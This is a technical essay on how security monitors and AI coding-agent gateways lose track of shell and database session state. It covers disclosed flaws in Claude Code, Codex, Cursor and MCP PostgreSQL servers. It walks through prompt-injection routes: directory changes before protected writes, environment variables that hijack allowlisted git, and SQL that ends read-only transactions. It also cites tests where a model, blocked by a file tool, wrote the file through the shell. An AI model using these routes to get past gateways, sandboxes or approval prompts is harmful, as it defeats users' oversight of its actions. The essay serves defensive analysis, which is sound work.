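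A monitor needs this state when a rule depends on the user. Systrace allowed such rules, and Provos's example is a server for SSH, the protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. To prevent root logins, the administrator lets the server start a shell only when the user isn't root. The server runs as root until somebody logs in, then switches to that person's identity and starts the shell. If Systrace's daemon missed the switch, it would refuse everyone a shell, and users would soon report the problem. The opposite error is worse and harder to notice. If a process has become root but the daemon still has it recorded as an ordinary user, the rule permits a root shell.

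For most file rules, an outdated identity does less harm, because the kernel still applies its normal permission checks after the monitor allows a call. Those checks are weaker protection where the monitor can grant privileges. Systrace could raise a program's privilege for a single system call, so that ping, for example, could create its raw socket without running as root throughout. If such a rule also depended on the user, a wrong identity in the daemon's record could give the privilege to the wrong user.

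Provos writes that the kernel sends the Systrace daemon a message when the user or group changes, and he presents this as the way to avoid replicating the operating system incorrectly. The table shows how the daemon obtained each kind of state, according to his paper and OpenBSD's manual.

| State | How the daemon obtained it |
|---|---|
| Working directory | borrowed from the process when resolving a name |
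| Effective user and group | message from the kernel after a system call changes either |
| Program the process is running | result of the call that starts a program, reported on request |
| Child processes | message when one starts or exits |
| Emulation, the Unix variant whose call numbers apply | message on a change, or a query |

As the last row shows, even the meaning of a call number can depend on earlier events. OpenBSD could run programs built for other systems, and the same number could then stand for a different call.

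The daemon kept its own copy of the user and group, which is shadow state, but the kernel both changed the authoritative values and notified the daemon of each change. Developers therefore didn't have to list every call that might alter an identity, and a failed setuid call produced no message because nothing had changed.

The copy could still be incomplete because the message has room for only one user number and one group number, whereas a process can belong to further groups that also count when it opens a file. Garfinkel and colleagues include those groups among the properties that Ostia's agent has to adopt. OpenBSD added the user and group message in October 2002, five months after the first version of Systrace. In June 2004 it added another to notify the daemon when a privileged process gives up its privileges by starting a new program.

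A monitor also needs the right credentials to watch a process. Jain and Sekar's monitor used the operating system's debugging facilities, which required it to run as root or under the same effective user as the program. Without that restriction, any user could start a setuid program and take control of it through a debugger. An ordinary user's monitor therefore can't follow a program into a more privileged identity, which is probably why a privileged process's return to an ordinary identity needed its own message.

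### When the monitor blocks a change of identity

A sandbox can make a system less secure by refusing to let a process change its user. Many servers start as root, do the one thing that requires it, and then call setuid to become an ordinary user. Garfinkel found that many such programs never check whether the call succeeded. If the sandbox refuses it, the program continues as root, running code written for an unprivileged process. He found this flaw in several common FreeBSD servers after only a casual look. He also saw programs ignore failed attempts to lower their resource limits or give up privileges on a descriptor.

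In these cases the monitor's record can be accurate. The program has the wrong state, since its later steps depend on a change that never took place. Garfinkel advises builders to allow all calls that reduce privilege, and to end the program if they must refuse a setuid call.

Systrace let a policy choose which error code a refused call returned, so that the program would get an error it could handle. Provos concedes that this doesn't help a program that handles errors badly. In 2011 OpenBSD added a policy that kills the process on a forbidden call, on the grounds that returning an error could cause dangerous misbehaviour in programs that don't expect one.

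Ostia instead ran sandboxed programs with no privileges and sent calls that set or read the user's identity to the agent, which imitated the kernel's rules. A program could "become" another user without any change in the kernel, and the agent then took on that identity when it opened a file. This duplicates OS code, which Garfinkel had warned against the year before. He and his colleagues knew that others considered these rules easy to get wrong, but they copied most of the code from Linux and found the job straightforward. They report no errors in it, though the copy would need updating when the kernel's rules changed.

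### Documented errors and documented burdens

The evidence that monitors lose track of session state is strongest for how they interpret path names. Janus's developer confirms that its working code misinterpreted them, but doesn't name an attack that used the error or explain how the team found it. Systrace had a gap between resolving a name and using it, which OpenBSD closed in 2003.

The sources document the burden of keeping a record of the working directory and root, but no failure of such a record. The first Janus blocked the calls that would have required tracking, and the later Janus and Systrace got the directory from the kernel, so none of the three had a directory record that could go wrong. Garfinkel worked out the two-thread attack and described its steps, but he does not report that anyone carried it out. Janus would have prevented it because it refused multi-threaded programs.

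The evidence that monitors lost track of credentials is indirect. Neither Provos nor Garfinkel describes a monitor that approved a call because it had the wrong user on record. The two messages that OpenBSD added after the first release suggest that the original design missed some credential changes, but a developer may have added the messages before anything went wrong. The unchecked setuid calls are actual flaws, but they are in the servers, and a monitor only exposes them.

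Few people may have written the kind of rule that would have revealed more such errors. OpenBSD later judged Systrace hard to use intelligently and counted one success, the sandbox around the part of its SSH server that runs before login. It listed races between check and use among the problems but did not mention Systrace losing track of directories or identities. OpenBSD removed Systrace from its kernel in April 2016.

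## Shell sessions in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Coding agents do much of their work through a Unix shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands. The shell has its own session state, so a gateway that checks shell commands one at a time has the same problem Janus had. It also has a new problem, because a single shell command can be a small program that changes that state while it is still running.

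Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex CLI (from OpenAI) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) each have their own tool gateway, which runs a command immediately, asks the user about it or refuses it. Each gateway has had a published flaw in how it handled directories or variables, which the vendor has fixed.

### What a shell carries between commands

When a shell runs an ordinary program such as git, it starts a new process. That process gets copies of the shell's working directory and exported variables, and any changes it makes to them disappear when it ends. The command that changes directory, cd, therefore has to be a built-in, which the shell carries out inside its own process. So do the commands that set variables, define functions or switch options. A gateway that only watches for dangerous programs will miss much of what changes a session.

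According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, but some state still carries over.

| State | What it does to a later command | Between two Claude Code commands |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | sets where relative paths start | persists while it stays inside the project or a folder the user has added |
| Exported variables | give settings to every program the shell starts | do not persist |
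| Functions and aliases | change what a command name does | only those from the user's startup file |
| Options | change how the shell reads a line or reacts to errors | only those from the user's startup file |
| Background jobs | keep running and can change files meanwhile | persist until they exit, someone stops them or a time limit ends them |

At the start of a session, Claude Code runs the user's shell startup file, captures the resulting functions, aliases and options, and applies them to every later command. To make a variable persist, a user can name a script in the CLAUDE_ENV_FILE setting. If a command moves outside the permitted folders, Claude Code returns to the project directory and adds a line to the result telling the model. It adds a similar line when a slow command moves to the background, because a change of directory inside that command won't carry over. Changes of directory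 never carry over in sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

Those added lines matter because the model also works from an estimate of the session's state, including the current directory, which it uses to write relative paths. If it has the wrong directory, a harmless plan can cause a write to the wrong place, even without an attacker.

The shell tool that Anthropic specifies for developers who use its models in their own software works the opposite way. Anthropic's *Bash tool* has the developer's application keep one shell process running, so the directory and variables persist from command to command. Functions, aliases and options would persist too, since they are held in the same process. A developer who puts a gateway in front of this tool has to account for every row of the table.

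The evidence for Codex is less complete. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* lists unified_exec and shell_snapshot as features that users can switch on or off. A September 2025 entry in *Commit graph*, a mirror of the project's commit history, introduces unified_exec as an interactive terminal whose sessions the agent can reuse. If the agent runs a shell in such a terminal and returns to it later, everything in the table persists. Judging only by its name, shell_snapshot may be similar to Claude Code's capture of the startup file.

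Cursor's *Terminal* says that commands run "directly in your terminal", but not what state survives between them. The flaw in Cursor worked because a variable set by one command was still there for the next, so Cursor kept shell state between commands, at least in the versions before the fix.

### Claude Code: a change of directory before a write

Claude Code asks the user before it writes to certain protected folders. One of them is .claude, which can contain the project's Claude Code settings, including rules about what the agent may do without asking. Before version 2.0.57, an agent could avoid this check by changing into the folder and writing from there.

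The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* (2026) attributes the flaw to a failure to validate directory changes "when combined with write operations to protected folders". To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context, for example by planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. GCVE's *GHSA-66Q4-VFJG-2QHH* (2026), which reproduces the GitHub advisory, lists every earlier version as affected and credits a reporter on the bug-bounty site HackerOne. Users with automatic updates received the fix.

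Neither advisory describes the faulty code, so this example is a reconstruction with harmless names. The project is in /work, and /work/drafts is protected. A command changes into drafts and then creates notes.txt. A gateway that resolves the file name from the directory where the command began gets /work/notes.txt, which is not protected, but the shell creates /work/drafts/notes.txt.

This looks like a missed transition, because the gateway did not account for the change of directory when it checked the write. Claude Code may instead have recorded the change and then resolved the path wrongly, which would make it a wrongly modelled transition. The advisories' wording fits a missed transition better.

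If the move and the write came in one command, the flaw also differs from the one in Janus. The gateway's record of the directory could have been accurate when the command arrived. Querying the shell first, the remedy that worked for sockets, would have returned /work, which was the current directory at that moment but not when the write ran. Fetching the state just before a system call makes sense because the call does only one thing, but a shell command may change the relevant state partway through.

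The gateway can read the whole command and follow the change of directory, but the change may fail because the folder doesn't exist or the user lacks permission. If the change fails, the shell skips the write when the two parts are joined with "&&", but writes in the old directory when they are joined with a semicolon. A careful gateway therefore has to check both /work/notes.txt and /work/drafts/notes.txt. This applies the rule about keeping a range of possible states to a single call. If the folder's name comes from a variable or from another program's output, the gateway may not be able to narrow the range at all, and then it should ask the user.

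### Codex: a boundary that the model could set

Codex relies on a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that lets commands write only inside a folder called the writable root. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could use a working directory generated by the model as the writable root, even when that directory was outside the folder where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, this allowed commands to write files anywhere the Codex process had permission to. GitHub scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for the one in Claude Code.

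Codex's error was to use a value from the request as the limit for judging that request. The model asked to run a command in a certain folder, and the command would have run there. Codex's information was therefore current, unlike in the stale-directory cases, and querying the shell would only have confirmed it. In the notation of the first section, the monitor filled in *m* from the call *c*, so *P(c, m)* compared the call with itself.

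None of the four ways to fail covers this case, in which the monitor trusted a value supplied by the model. The permitted folder is the user's decision, not part of the shell's state, so the monitor should have kept its own record of it. By the earlier test, if the user's value and the model's value differ, the user's is correct.

The fix in Codex 0.39.0 follows that reasoning by basing the boundary on where the user started the session. It also canonicalizes and validates the path. Later commands can't change where the session began, so the monitor can safely record it once. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with the report and notes that the flaw did not affect the sandbox's block on network access, presumably because that block did not depend on a directory.

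An agent may still have good reasons to work in a second folder. Claude Code has a tool for entering a worktree, an additional working copy of a code repository. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, entering a worktree outside the usual folder moves both the session's directory and its write access there, so Claude Code has asked the user first since version 2.1.206. Moving the boundary is reasonable as long as someone other than the model agrees to it.

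### Cursor: built-ins that needed no approval

Cursor users can list commands that the agent may run without asking. In versions before 2.3, some shell built-ins ran without approval even though they weren't on the list. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to set, change or remove environment variables that influence trusted commands, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), the finders' account published by Pillar Security, explains how the built-ins got through. Besides applying the user's allowlist, Cursor checked on its own server whether a command was an actual executable. This check treated certain built-ins, such as those that set variables, as safe, so Cursor ran them without asking the user even when the allowlist was empty.

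The harm comes in a later command. A planted instruction leads the agent to set an environment variable, and Cursor silently runs the shell built-in that does this. The agent later runs git, which the user put on the allowlist months ago. Git uses certain environment variables to choose helper programs, such as the one that displays its output, so it can start a program the attacker chose. The allowlist entry hasn't changed, but the command no longer does what the user had in mind.

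The gateway missed this transition much as Janus missed dup2. It received the built-in but did not treat it as a change to any relevant state. A user who approves commands one at a time is also a monitor with an incomplete picture of the session. If Cursor asked the user about the git command, the prompt showed a familiar command, and the user had never been shown the earlier built-in.

Lisichkin also describes ways a built-in could write a file or run code without a second command. These parsing failures are at least as serious, but they involve no session state, so they are not examples of drift.

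Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its server-side parser can't classify a command, and its new guidelines discourage reliance on allowlists. Asking in such cases is the strict rule for unknown events, and it's a sound choice here. However, a command that changes the session would still get through if the parser classified it as harmless.

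### Why a gateway cannot model every variable

It would be hard to prevent flaws like Cursor's by having the gateway record each environment variable the agent sets and consider the values when it judges the next command. Tracking the working directory this way is at least conceivable, because the kernel gives a directory one fixed meaning. An environment variable is just a name with some text attached. Most have no effect until a program reads them, and which variables are read and how they are used differs between programs.

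To predict how a variable will affect a command, a gateway would therefore need a record of what every program does with every variable, in the version installed on that machine. The record would also have to cover any programs the command starts, because they inherit its environment. In Lisichkin's example, running an ordinary Python script leads to another language's interpreter executing an attacker's code. The attack uses three variables, which different programs read in turn. A table with separate entries for Python and each variable would not reveal it.

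Even a complete table of installed software would go out of date during the session, because coding agents write programs. An agent can write a test script that reads a variable whose name it has just made up. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether a given input changes what the program does. This is a standard result in computability theory, and more research into git and Python would not remove that limit.

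Some session state determines which program a command runs. The shell finds "git" by searching a list of folders stored in a variable, but a function or alias named "git" takes precedence over that search. If an agent can change any of these, a gateway rule that allows "git" by name doesn't guarantee what the shell will run.

A blocklist of dangerous variables catches only those that somebody has already thought of. Lisichkin's Python example builds on research from 2020, well before people gave agents a shell, so a diligent vendor could have blocked the variables it uses, but the list would still miss the next combination someone finds.

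But a gateway can guard against changes to environment variables without interpreting them, because it only has to compare or copy text. It can compare the entire environment with one the user has accepted and stop if anything differs, or it can set the environment itself.

### What tests in October 2026 found

The three advisories describe old versions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nankai and Tsinghua universities, reports measurements of more recent ones. It treats coding agents as operating systems and looks for the protections they lack. Its thirteen experiments covered Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0, but not Cursor.

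Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access, and all three products used the same model. In scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls to test what the product itself blocks. In the other runs, the model chose its own actions, with five runs per setting. The permission mode also varied, from the default, through one that accepts file edits, to a bypass mode that skips permission prompts.

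One experiment used both each product's own file tool and a shell command to try to write the same file outside the project folder. In bypass mode, the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI wrote the file. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, including when the path went through a link or used `..` to move up a folder. The shell command wrote the file in all three products. When the real model was given the task in Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

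No attacker was involved in those four runs. The model was working on a task and, when one tool returned an error, used another. A path check inside one tool is therefore a weak boundary even when the agent is not malicious.

The paper's summary is a little broader than this result. According to the summary, checks sit in individual tools and not in the process, so a write that the file tool refuses succeeds through the shell. This happened in bypass mode, where the user has knowingly given up most protection. In the other two modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both worked. Codex's sandbox checks the process, so Codex's default setting is a counterexample to the general claim.

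Network access followed a similar pattern. The built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address was internal, but a shell command reached an internal machine in both products and in Codex CLI. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent did this in five runs of five, Gemini CLI's did it in one, and Claude Code's agent never tried.

In a different experiment, Li and colleagues found an actual stale record. They started a background task and then tried to stop it by its identifier, five times per product. Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its table, but the process kept running. The kernel's process list is authoritative, so Claude Code's table was wrong from then on, just as it would be after a wrongly modelled transition. Codex CLI did stop the task, by sending an interrupt to its terminal session. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping a task.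 A gateway that allows some action "once the server has stopped" shouldn't rely on such a table.

The researchers also resumed saved sessions, and the permission mode did not carry over in any of three runs. A user who had chosen bypass has to choose it again, which is a mild nuisance and arguably a safeguard. A user who had chosen something stricter than the default may return to a looser session without noticing, since the restored conversation suggests that nothing has changed. Either way, anyone who assumes that the old mode still applies is wrong about the session's starting mode. With only three runs, the true rate of losing the mode could be as low as about 44% if the outcome varies at random, by the same formula that gives the paper's figure of 57% for five out of five.

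The conversation did carry over, and none of the products checked where it came from. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the saved transcript in the correct format, and each product loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. Forged records in a wrong format had no effect. An attacker needs write access to the user's files, but in bypass mode Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. So a gateway that rebuilds its session record from the transcript after a resume could be relying on a file that the agent has edited.

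### A fresh process for every command

The most direct remedy is to have no session. If every command runs in a new shell that starts in a known directory with known variables, nothing an earlier command did to its shell can affect a later one. The gateway's record of the starting state is correct each time because its own side set that state.

mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small coding agent, works this way. Its page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, explains that it runs every action with subprocess.run, a Python function that starts a new process, instead of keeping a shell session open. The stated reasons are practical. Independent actions are trivial to sandbox, because a developer only has to replace that function with the command that runs something inside a container, and they are easy to scale up. Protecting a monitor from stale state isn't among the reasons, but that benefit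 comes with the design.

Some state survives, including files and sometimes background processes. Those files include configuration that the next shell or git command will read. One advantage of Claude Code capturing the startup file only once, at the start of the session, is that if an agent edits the file, the new functions and aliases shouldn't take effect until the next session. The file still needs protection, because they would take effect then.

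The main drawback of starting a fresh process for each command is inconvenience, but it also affects security. Without a persistent directory, an agent running tests in a subfolder must change directory, set a variable and start the test program in a single command every time. The state then changes within a call rather than between calls, which is probably where the Claude Code flaw was. A fresh process alone would not have prevented that flaw if the directory change and the write were in the same command.

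A tool can avoid this by taking the directory and the variables as separate fields of the call, so the gateway can read them without parsing shell syntax. Codex's model-generated directory seems to have been such a field. The field itself was fine, and the design is safe if the gateway checks the requested directory against a boundary from another source.

Claude Code lets the working directory persist between commands if it is inside the project, but nothing else that a command sets. This seems a good compromise for most work. Developers would miss the directory most, and because Claude Code itself passes it to each new process, its record of the directory is authoritative between commands. Ostia did much the same with its agents. Users who want less persistence can set an option that makes every command start in the project directory.

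### A constructed environment

A new process inherits its parent's environment by default. The program that starts the command can instead build an environment from scratch, with a short list of variables and values that the user or vendor has chosen. As long as the command runs with those values, the gateway doesn't have to account for how each variable affects each program.

This would have stopped the delayed attack in Cursor if Cursor had rebuilt the environment for each command. Lisichkin similarly recommends treating built-ins that set variables as sensitive operations and considering a separate environment for each agent session. A separate environment for each session would not be enough to stop the attack he describes, because the agent can set the variable and run the git command in the same session.

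Someone has to maintain the list of variables. Developers' tools use them to choose a Python installation, find the company proxy and log in to a package server, among other things. If the list is too short, builds fail for reasons that are hard to diagnose. If the user copies in everything from their own shell to stop the failures, the environment is still fixed, but it may contain secrets that most commands don't need. Claude Code's CLAUDE_ENV_FILE is a convenient compromise, but its protection depends on the agent being unable to edit the script.

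Leaving a secret out of a command's environment may also fail to hide it if the secret is in the environment of another program the user is running. Li and colleagues found that under all three products a process could read the environment of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the real model to read a secret this way, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs, Claude Code's printed it in four of five, and Gemini CLI's masked it every time.

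Programs also take settings from files. Git can read the name of its display program from a configuration file or an environment variable. So a constructed environment blocks changes made through variables but not through files, unless something also protects the files.

### A sandbox that checks the file actually reached

An operating-system sandbox checks access in the kernel when a process opens a file. The gateway doesn't need to track the current directory, and a write to a protected folder fails whether the directory changed in an earlier command, in the same command or inside a script. The sandbox also avoids the gap between check and use that affected Janus and Systrace.

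OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes such a sandbox as the default. It blocks network access and typically limits Codex to the current workspace, while a separate policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar sandbox. On macOS it uses the system's Seatbelt facility, which covers a command and every process the command starts. On Linux it uses Landlock, a kernel feature for restricting file access, or a fallback. Claude Code also has such a sandbox, but in tests by Li and colleagues it relied by default on the approval prompt to prevent writes outside the project.

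A sandbox limits the damage from an attack like the one on Cursor but doesn't prevent the attack. A variable could still lead git to start the wrong program. But that program would be a child of a sandboxed command, so it couldn't write outside the workspace or contact arbitrary machines.

Cursor's sandbox also protects certain files inside the workspace, including .git/config, which holds settings that git reads, and .git/hooks, which holds programs that git runs automatically. This partly addresses the problem of settings stored in files.

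The kernel enforces whatever boundary it is given. In the Codex versions with the flaw, it would have blocked any write outside the writable root, but the root was in the wrong place. Although a sandbox removes the need to track where a command writes, the monitor still has to establish which locations are writable.

The larger practical problem is that many legitimate commands need more access than the sandbox permits. Installing software may require writes outside the workspace, and publishing a package requires the network. Cursor's recommended mode, Auto-review, sends such commands to a classifier, a small language model that judges them. If a restriction makes a command fail in the sandbox, the agent can rerun it outside, where commands have the most access, after the classifier has reviewed it. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow commands it should block and block commands it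 should allow. Reading the scripts that a command would run helps the classifier, but its decision is again a prediction about what the command will do.

Allowlisted commands are another exception. In Auto-review they run immediately, while "other shell commands" use the sandbox where possible, so the allowlist appears to take a command out of the sandbox. If a variable that the agent set in the sandbox could reach an allowlisted command outside it, the old flaw would return in a new form. *Terminal* and *Run Modes* don't specify whether this is possible. A cautious user can keep the allowlist empty, but this means more reviews.

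A sandbox can also change the information programs get about their environment. On Linux, a command inside Cursor's sandbox appears to run as user 0, the administrator, although it has no administrator powers outside the sandbox. Scripts that pass the user's number to another tool, for example to set a file's owner, then pass the wrong number. Cursor supplies the original number in a separate variable, and developers have to adapt their scripts to use it.

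By default, Cursor lets the agent read files outside the workspace without approval. Version 3.23 added a stricter setting on 1 October 2026. Under the default setting, the sandbox mainly limits writes and network access, so a rule like "don't read the payroll file" would need additional configuration.

This kind of sandbox also keeps no history, so it has no record that a file in the workspace came from an untrusted page an hour earlier. Tether and similar policy engines trace each command's effects in an attempt to add that history. Without it, an agent can alter a build script in the project while staying within its permissions, and the developer may later run that script in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox.

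## Database connections: read-only mode and pooled sessions

AI agents often query databases to answer questions, and developers usually make this access read-only so that a mistaken or planted instruction can't change the data. Several MCP tool servers did this by setting a flag on the database session, but the agent's queries could turn the flag off. Each of these servers is both the gateway and the tool. It receives the agent's query, adds its safeguard and passes the query to the database.

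Most documented cases involve PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Clients send it statements in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing tables, and can put several in one string, separated by semicolons.

### What a PostgreSQL connection remembers

Opening a connection starts a session, and closing the connection ends it. In between, PostgreSQL keeps state that affects later statements.

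| State | What it does to a later statement |
|---|---|
| Open transaction | decides whether a change becomes permanent at once or waits for the rest of its group |
| Read-only flag | makes PostgreSQL refuse most writes |
| Current role | decides whose privileges apply |
| Search path | decides which table a short name refers to |
| Other settings | set time limits, for example, or supply values that access rules read |
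| Prepared statements, temporary tables, locks | stay available, or keep blocking others, until something removes them |

A transaction is a group of statements whose changes take effect together or not at all. Committing it makes the changes permanent, and rolling it back discards them. A statement sent outside a transaction commits immediately. Rolling back also restores settings the transaction changed, but it leaves prepared statements and some locks in place.

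The search path works much like a working directory. PostgreSQL groups tables into schemas, and a query for "orders" uses the first table with that name on the path. A gateway that allows reads of one "orders" table and forbids reads of another must therefore track the path or require queries to include the schema name.

Row-level security adds rules to a table to limit which rows a role may see or change. Suppose a sales platform keeps every merchant's orders in one table. A rule can compare the merchant number in each row with a session setting, such as app.merchant, which the platform's code sets after a merchant logs in. PostgreSQL enforces the rule reliably, but an ordinary role can change a custom setting like this one, so the rule selects the right merchant's orders only if app.merchant holds the right number.

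### A lost transaction in the reference server

Anthropic published a reference PostgreSQL server for MCP that offered read-only queries. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reproduces the server's code. For each call, the server took a connection from a pool, began a read-only transaction and sent the agent's text to PostgreSQL unchanged. It then rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

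The server left PostgreSQL to determine whether the agent's SQL was a write, because PostgreSQL can do this most reliably. This follows the advice that came out of Janus. The server only had to keep the transaction open until the agent's SQL had finished running.

It could be wrong about this because its database driver accepted several statements in one query string, and one of them could end the transaction. The table traces a call containing three statements.

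| Step | Statement | State the server's code assumes | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | server: begin a read-only transaction | read-only transaction open | the same |
| 2 | agent: an ordinary query | read-only transaction open | the same |
| **3** | **agent: end the transaction** | **read-only transaction open** | **no transaction, writes allowed** |
| 4 | agent: delete a table | read-only, so PostgreSQL will refuse | PostgreSQL deletes the table |
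| 5 | server: roll back | nothing has changed, connection clean | nothing left to roll back, table gone |

The transition missed at step 3 happened inside a single call, as the change of directory probably did in Claude Code, so checking the transaction's status before the call wouldn't have helped. Checking afterwards would at least have revealed the problem. PostgreSQL reports whether a transaction is open each time it finishes a piece of text, and at step 5 it also warned that no transaction was in progress. The server's code acted on neither, and by then the deletion was already permanent.

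This server's shadow state was implicit in the order of its lines of code, since the code after "begin" only makes sense if the transaction is still open. The server had no "read-only" variable that could hold a wrong value, so a reviewer who searched the program for copies of database state would not have found one.

An attacker needed little skill. In Datadog's example, a user asks a chatbot to run a certain query "as is", and the agent passes the text along.

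The patched server sends the text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL parses before running and rejects if it contains more than one command. An agent can still send a single statement that ends the transaction, but only the server's rollback follows it, and the next call begins a new transaction. The server also closes the connection after every call, which discards any other changes the call made to the session.

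Reports, fixes and archiving overlapped, so the dates are easy to confuse:

- On 19 November 2024, the first version appeared, already with the flaw.
- On 27 November 2024, a researcher reported it through HackerOne.
- On 1 April 2025, a Datadog engineer, unaware of the earlier report, reported it again and supplied a patch.
- On 9 April 2025, the software company Zed Industries applied the patch to its own version of the server, @zeddotdev/postgres-context-server 0.1.4.
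- On 29 May 2025, Anthropic fixed the code in its repository and archived the server.
- 10 July 2025 is the date Datadog gives for the server's deprecation.

The fix in Anthropic's repository was never released. When Datadog published its account on 21 August 2025, version 0.6.2 on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, still had the flaw and was being downloaded about 21,000 times a week. Some later accounts wrongly date the discovery to 2026. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), for example, dates Datadog's article to April 2026.

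### The same flaw in pgAdmin, and a repair that needed repairing

pgAdmin 4 is a program for managing PostgreSQL databases. NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail* describes how its AI Assistant ran SQL written by a language model inside a read-only transaction, to prevent changes to the data. As in the reference server, the text could contain several statements. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-12045*, a text that began by ending the transaction had its remaining statements run outside it, and the final rollback had no effect.

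The attacker can inject a prompt through anything in the database that the assistant later reads, without talking to the assistant directly. The query then runs with the privileges of the pgAdmin user's database role, which are broad if that user is an administrator. OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and lists remote code execution among its consequences.

The flaw affected versions from 9.13 until 9.16, which added a check before the transaction. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026), after the fix the assistant accepted only text that began with one of six reading verbs, and refused transaction commands and changes to settings, among other things. PostgreSQL's read-only mode stayed on to catch writes inside statements that look like reads.

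Six weeks later pgAdmin had a second advisory. The new check used sqlparse, a Python library that splits SQL into statements, to confirm that a query contained only one statement. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) explains that PostgreSQL by default treats a backslash before a quotation mark as an ordinary character, but sqlparse does not. The check could therefore count one statement in text that PostgreSQL ran as several, and one of those could again end the transaction.

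The second parser in pgAdmin failed in much the same way as Janus's own path-resolving code. How PostgreSQL reads that backslash also depends on a setting, which PostgreSQL 18 lets a session change, so even a perfect copy of the parser would have needed access to the session's state.

The developers next tried to have PostgreSQL count the statements by sending the text as a prepared statement, as in Datadog's patch. The candidate fix used an option in psycopg, the Python driver, but psycopg silently ignores that option when the connection's threshold for preparing statements is unset. pgAdmin leaves the threshold unset by default on every server connection, so the fix did nothing, even though the code appeared to make PostgreSQL check the text.

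The fix that worked sets the threshold directly on a connection that the assistant opens for one query and doesn't reuse. The developers tested it on a running PostgreSQL 18 server, where the bypass succeeded under the old default and failed under the new setting. Version 9.17 contains the fix. Earlier versions from 9.13 onward are affected, including the one with the first attempted fix.

### AWS's list of forbidden words

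A server can also try to recognise dangerous statements itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a PostgreSQL server for MCP whose default read-only mode refuses text containing words from a list. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) says that the list was incomplete before version 1.1.7, so crafted SQL might modify data despite the read-only mode. The attacker would have to place the SQL in content that a legitimate user's session submits.

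HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a third-party comparison of versions 1.1.6 and 1.1.7, shows that the check missed set_config, a PostgreSQL function that changes a session setting from inside an ordinary query. The list included SET, the statement that makes the same change, but the check looked for it only as a whole word. Janus missed dup2 in much the same way.

HOL overstates the risk when it adds that a query could defeat row-level security by using set_config to turn off the row_security setting. In PostgreSQL, when that setting is off, a query that a rule would have filtered fails with an error, unless the role was already exempt from the rules. HOL also names a setting that can suppress the database's automatic checks on changes, but normally only a superuser, PostgreSQL's unrestricted administrator, may change it. A custom setting like app.merchant is a more realistic target, because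 no special privilege protects it and a rule may depend on it. Version 1.1.7 refuses all use of set_config in read-only mode. According to HOL, when the operator allows writes, this version refuses set_config only for the two settings HOL names, so a query could still change app.merchant.

The new version also blocks dblink, a family of functions that open connections from one database to another. HOL is concerned that an attacker could use them to reach internal machines. A dblink connection is also a separate session, so if it leads back to the same database, the read-only transaction on the first connection doesn't cover it.

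Version 1.1.7 reached the Python package index on 25 June 2026, more than two months before AWS published its bulletin on 4 September. Five days after the bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described another gap that the same version closes. The check missed a form of the COPY statement that passes rows to an operating-system command on the database's host.

### Failing to recognise a write

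That last gap has nothing to do with losing track of the session. PostgreSQL permits this form of COPY even in an open read-only transaction, provided the role has sufficient privileges, because it changes no table. We can sort these flaws by asking whether the database would have refused the harmful statement if the session had been in the state the server assumed. If so, the server had lost track of state; otherwise, it had failed to recognise the statement as harmful.

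The reference server and both pgAdmin flaws belong to the first group, and Node.js Security describes the same lost transaction in another case. Many "read-only" failures belong to the second:

- AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) concerns its server for DocumentDB, a document database. Before version 1.0.12, two processing steps that write their results to the database passed the read-only check.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) says that comments placed inside a statement could get it past the check in AWS's MySQL server.
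- OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) covers ProxySQL, a program that sits between clients and their databases. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8, its read-only tool for MCP compared the text with a list of forbidden fragments and looked at its first keyword. The finder, Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, explains that the tool then ran the text on a connection that accepted several statements, so a read could come first and a write second.
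- OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a server that tested whether the text started with SELECT.

ProxySQL's flaw resembles the reference server's because in both an agent slips in a second statement. But the ProxySQL session was writable throughout, with no read-only transaction to end, and the tool misclassified the text. Accepting only one statement per call helps with both.

The broadest evidence comes from Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester. In a September talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) reported examining 19 servers advertised as read-only and finding flaws in 18, each within 30 minutes. Vivek summarises an earlier series, which Hildebrand published in July and which described bypasses in 14 servers, including the official MariaDB server. Those 14 are probably among the 18.

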